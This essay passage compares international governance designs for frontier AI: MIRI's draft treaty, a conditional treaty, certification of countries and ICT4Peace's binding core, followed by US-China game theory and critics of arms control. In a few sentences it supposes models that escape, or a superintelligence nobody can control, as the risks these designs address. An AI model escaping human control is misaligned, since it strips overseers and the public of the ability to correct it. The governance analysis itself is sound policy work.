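*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify whole countries instead of companies or models. The organisation would check whether a country's AI regulations and their enforcement met agreed standards, and each country would regulate its own developers. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the proposal set the threshold at 10^24 FLOP. A state could presumably leave by giving up its certificate, but its companies could then no longer sell products that relied on its AI to members.

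Aviation already has something similar. The US Federal Aviation Administration rates how well other governments supervise their airlines. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021, and for more than two years no Mexican airline could add a route to the United States, however well it maintained its planes.

The least demanding design comes from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) proposes a binding core that covers only loss of control over the most advanced systems and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. A model falls under it if its training exceeded a threshold between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP and it has shown capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. The UN's scientific panel would review the threshold at fixed intervals. Outside the core, states would cooperate voluntarily in areas such as testing methods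 and the format of incident reports, and would decide everything else for themselves.

Stauffacher thinks most countries will reject any binding rule that looks like an attempt by the leaders to stop others from catching up, so he pairs binding rules with a promise of access. Richer countries would help others to adapt open models, share regional computing centres and treat some open models as public goods. None of his three layers includes an inspectorate or terms for leaving.

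### How the designs compare

The ratings below assume that states adopted each design roughly as its authors describe it.

| Design | Predictability | Consent | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Moderate: exact limits, which one official can change overnight | Very hard to get: the leading states would halt their best developers and could lose votes | Strong on paper: monitored chips, inspections and exclusion |
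| Conditional treaty | Moderate: a clear trigger, but uncertain audit results | Hard: foreign institutes might pause a state's own developers | Moderate: a power to pause, if home governments back it |
| Certified countries | Fairly good for developers, who follow domestic law | Easier: each state keeps its own regulator | Strong against small states, weak against large ones |
| ICT4Peace's core | Low: a narrow scope, but no defined duties | Easiest: most states give up very little | Weak: nobody inspects |

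The United States and China are least likely to accept the designs that would be easiest to enforce against them. This fits the argument about shallow treaties in Downs et al.

### What each design has to give up

MIRI's draft treaty makes cheating difficult by putting chips where other states can find them. Each party must gather its larger clusters into declared facilities and register them with the agency within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. MIRI acknowledges in its commentary that this also makes the chips easier to destroy, which parties might do if a state persisted in breaking the treaty. Its precedent is the nuclear deal in which Iran agreed to keep its working centrifuges at two sites, both of which Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025.

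The bombing of Iran's nuclear sites, seven years after the United States left the Iran deal, gives Beijing a strong reason to be wary of concentrating its chips in a few known buildings. Those buildings would remain exposed to attack even if the other side left the treaty. If states dispersed their chips for safety, however, inspectors would have far more places to visit. The draft lets the agency inspect military data centres less intrusively, which might reassure some generals. The commentary concedes that other states may find this unfair.

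The agency can act quickly, but this makes its rules less predictable. Its director-general can change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, and the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. If the director-general cut the limit to 10^23 FLOP, a training run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP that the agency had already allowed could become illegal partway through. As with a technical annex, exempting runs already under way would remove much of the unfairness, and the agency could still pause any that looked dangerous.

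The United States might also lack the legal power to promise the ban on research. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, in which the government blocks speech before it happens. American courts very rarely allow this, and a treaty can't override the US Constitution. MIRI's draft cites the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but courts haven't settled whether that law is constitutional. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. So even if the Senate ratified the whole treaty, an American court could refuse to enforce part of it.

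The difficulty with the conditional treaty is deciding who has to prove what. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also describe an argument by a researcher named Righetti that a model that can't do well on a test of dangerous biology is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. He would prefer conclusive tests, such as a trial of whether non-experts could make one with the model's help. Such a trial takes time and can be run only after the model has been built.

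An institute that has to prove danger will probably pause few training runs, and pause them late. Miotti and Wasil would make the developer prove safety instead, but since nobody knows how to do that for a very capable model, a strict institute could refuse every developer. The first version makes planning easier for developers, while the hospital manager in C would have less to worry about under the second. A reasonable compromise would start with the burden on the institute and move it to the developer once a test had found a dangerous capability. The developer would then know roughly when it had to produce evidence, though not whether the evidence would be enough.

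Certifying countries works best on those that need the certifier's market, as Mexico needed American routes. No country took comparable action against the United States after two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, even though American regulators had left much of the checking of that plane to Boeing. China and then Europe grounded the plane before the Americans did, but they did not bar American airlines from opening new routes.

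An AI certifier would have the same problem. If it withdrew the American certificate, members would have to stop importing products that relied on American AI. Those products probably now include much of the software in their offices and some of the cars on their roads, and customs officers couldn't tell which ones they were. A less drastic penalty, as with the MAX, could let members reject one dangerous model without decertifying the country that produced it. But members would then have to assess individual models, and the appeal of certifying countries was that each government would do most of that work at home.

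Stauffacher's ICT4Peace proposal leaves out obligations to attract signatures. It specifies which models the binding core covers, but not what their developers must do or stop doing. It also measures a model's capability against the previous state of the art. The first developer to build a model far beyond that level is therefore covered, but a rival that matches that model six months later isn't, although its model is just as dangerous. An absolute test, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended network, would avoid this.

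His precedent is also weaker than it looks. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on extra standards for banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system and left other banks to national regulators. Those standards come from the Basel Committee, whose decisions have no legal force, so the precedent for the binding core is soft law that governments chose to write into their own statutes. The arrangement has worked fairly well, partly because regulators in the main financial centres wanted it to. But in March 2023 the Swiss authorities announced that Credit Suisse met the requirements for such banks, and four days later they arranged its emergency sale. A frontier developer could likewise pass its checks in the same week that its model escapes.

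The promise of access is also easy to break. Stauffacher compares it to Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered peaceful nuclear technology in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. He accepts that many poorer countries feel they never got their share, so he wants real funding early on. C would be wise to ask for the computing centre before ratifying.

### Whether two rivals would hold back

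All four designs need the United States and China, and neither government has agreed to limit its developers. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is still the rational choice for each of them. Its sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that states can constrain frontier AI development and deployment in ways that others can verify and independently audit.

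Whether restraint is rational depends heavily on how dangerous racing is. Suppose, with invented figures, that A gains 10 units if it races ahead alone and loses 20 if B does. Each state that races also adds to the chance of a disaster that would cost A 100 units. A's expected results are then:

| | Each racer adds 5 percentage points of risk | Each racer adds 15 percentage points of risk |
|---|---|---|
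| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Only A races | +5 | −5 |
| Only B races | −25 | −35 |
| Both race | −10 | −30 |

In the middle column, A does better by racing whatever B does, which is the prisoner's dilemma again. In the last column, A should hold back if B does and race if B races. Martin and Kelly's conclusion is right if the last column matches the real payoffs, but even then, with these numbers, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same.

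That belief doesn't require goodwill. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could work without trust. A country may think its rival's promises are worthless and still sign, provided its inspectors can see what the rival's data centres are doing.

### The case against AI arms control

Some critics think any such agreement would be harmful, however well drafted. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, point out that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so much in it. Their publisher, the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), sets out the objections in more detail on its website. According to NIPP, arms control works by counting and capping weapons, but AI is a general-purpose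 capability, and states compete over the industrial inputs that produce it. NIPP also argues that China knows it is behind in models and advanced hardware, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up.

Most of the designs above rely on counting chips and operations, which are among the industrial inputs that NIPP says the competition is about. They don't depend on counting AI itself, which NIPP is right to say nobody can do the way inspectors count missiles. Treaties can also cover things that have ordinary uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bans chlorine as a weapon but allows its use in treating drinking water. NIPP's objection applies more strongly to MIRI's research ban, because nobody can count ideas that make training cheaper.

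In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed that, for perhaps ten years, factories stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. In an interview in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, one of them, the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explains that the new chips would leave out certain operations that training needs. People could then go on using AI while development of new frontier models paused. However, the millions of chips already in data centres can still train models, so states would have to monitor or retire them.

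The argument about China's advantage is harder to answer because it depends on the terms. If both countries stop at 10^24 FLOP, China can catch up to the limit and erase the American lead, which is close to what NIPP fears. If the deal preserves the American lead, China has no reason to sign. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks that China will reject a deal that puts it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to threaten to throttle China to encourage a mutual deal. American critics and Chinese officials could therefore each conclude that the same draft treaty favors the other side.

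ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions whether the United States would lose its lead by slowing down. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American developers. They train on the outputs of American models, for example, and copy methods that American laboratories have already shown to work. If American companies held each new model back for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six more months to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would reduce the lead, but probably not eliminate it.

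This answers NIPP reasonably well if the estimates are right, but they are uncertain because nobody can observe how fast Chinese laboratories would move on their own. The argument also weakens the case for a treaty, because if the United States can slow down alone without falling behind, it can pass a statute without persuading Beijing. People in C would still want the treaty, because an American statute does nothing about Chinese models.

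NIPP draws parallels with Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and with Soviet nuclear arms control, and both countries cheated. Germany secretly trained military pilots in the Soviet Union in the 1920s and early 1930s, and the Soviet Union later built a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke its 1972 treaty with the United States on missile defences. American satellites spotted the radar in 1983, and Moscow admitted the breach in 1989. Detection worked in that case, but the response was slow. A large AI data centre is at least as hard to hide as a radar, though six years would be far too long to wait for a response.

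UN Today makes the objection more broadly, arguing that a comprehensive treaty is unrealistic because AI is so hard to define and measure that verification is nearly impossible. That seems too pessimistic for large training runs but roughly right for small research projects. UN Today proposes instead that the major powers agree gradually on thresholds, testing standards and incident reports, which resembles Stauffacher's voluntary layer with the United States and China in charge.

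### Whether nuclear weapons are the right comparison

Other critics don't object to international rules, but think that people who design them have learned too much from the bomb. Regroup Playbook notes that governments kept nuclear technology behind locked doors from the start, whereas AI is already part of daily life. It recommends civil aviation as a model, because the industry grew enormously under common rules. When a fault disrupted American radar and radio links in the autumn of 2026, more than 3,500 planes landed safely within four hours because everyone had fallback procedures. (Stauffacher calls aviation the comparison people reach for most often, but thinks bank regulation is a closer match.)

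Aviation is a good model for handling ordinary failures, such as an agent getting into a statistics portal. Investigators study each accident, regulators change the rules, and later planes are safer. But this method works only if people survive the accidents and can learn from them. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, even the first accident might do unacceptable harm. Aviation also took decades to become safe, as UN Today points out, and there may be only a few years to make frontier AI safe.

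*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, defends a superintelligence treaty but accepts that the nuclear comparison is imperfect, since the market for AI is much larger and so are the hoped-for benefits. It argues that another difference favours a treaty, because a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, while a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its builder along with everyone else. On this view, the precedents show that states have accepted similar terms before, but not that they would easily do so again.

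That reply persuades only people who already think the danger is great, because it assumes that the last column of the table describes the world. Someone who thinks racing adds very little risk can accept all of Martin and Kelly's reasoning and still want to race. Evidence about what the models can do might change that person's mind, but better inspections wouldn't.

Governments may not wait for the evidence, or may not get it in time. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) warns that frontier laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design regulations, which is a reason to negotiate early. MIRI's preferred precedent for acting early is the 1995 protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people. States agreed to it before such lasers were in wide use, when few armies had them and even fewer wanted them, whereas an AI agreement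 would require the United States and China to give up something they both already have and want more of.
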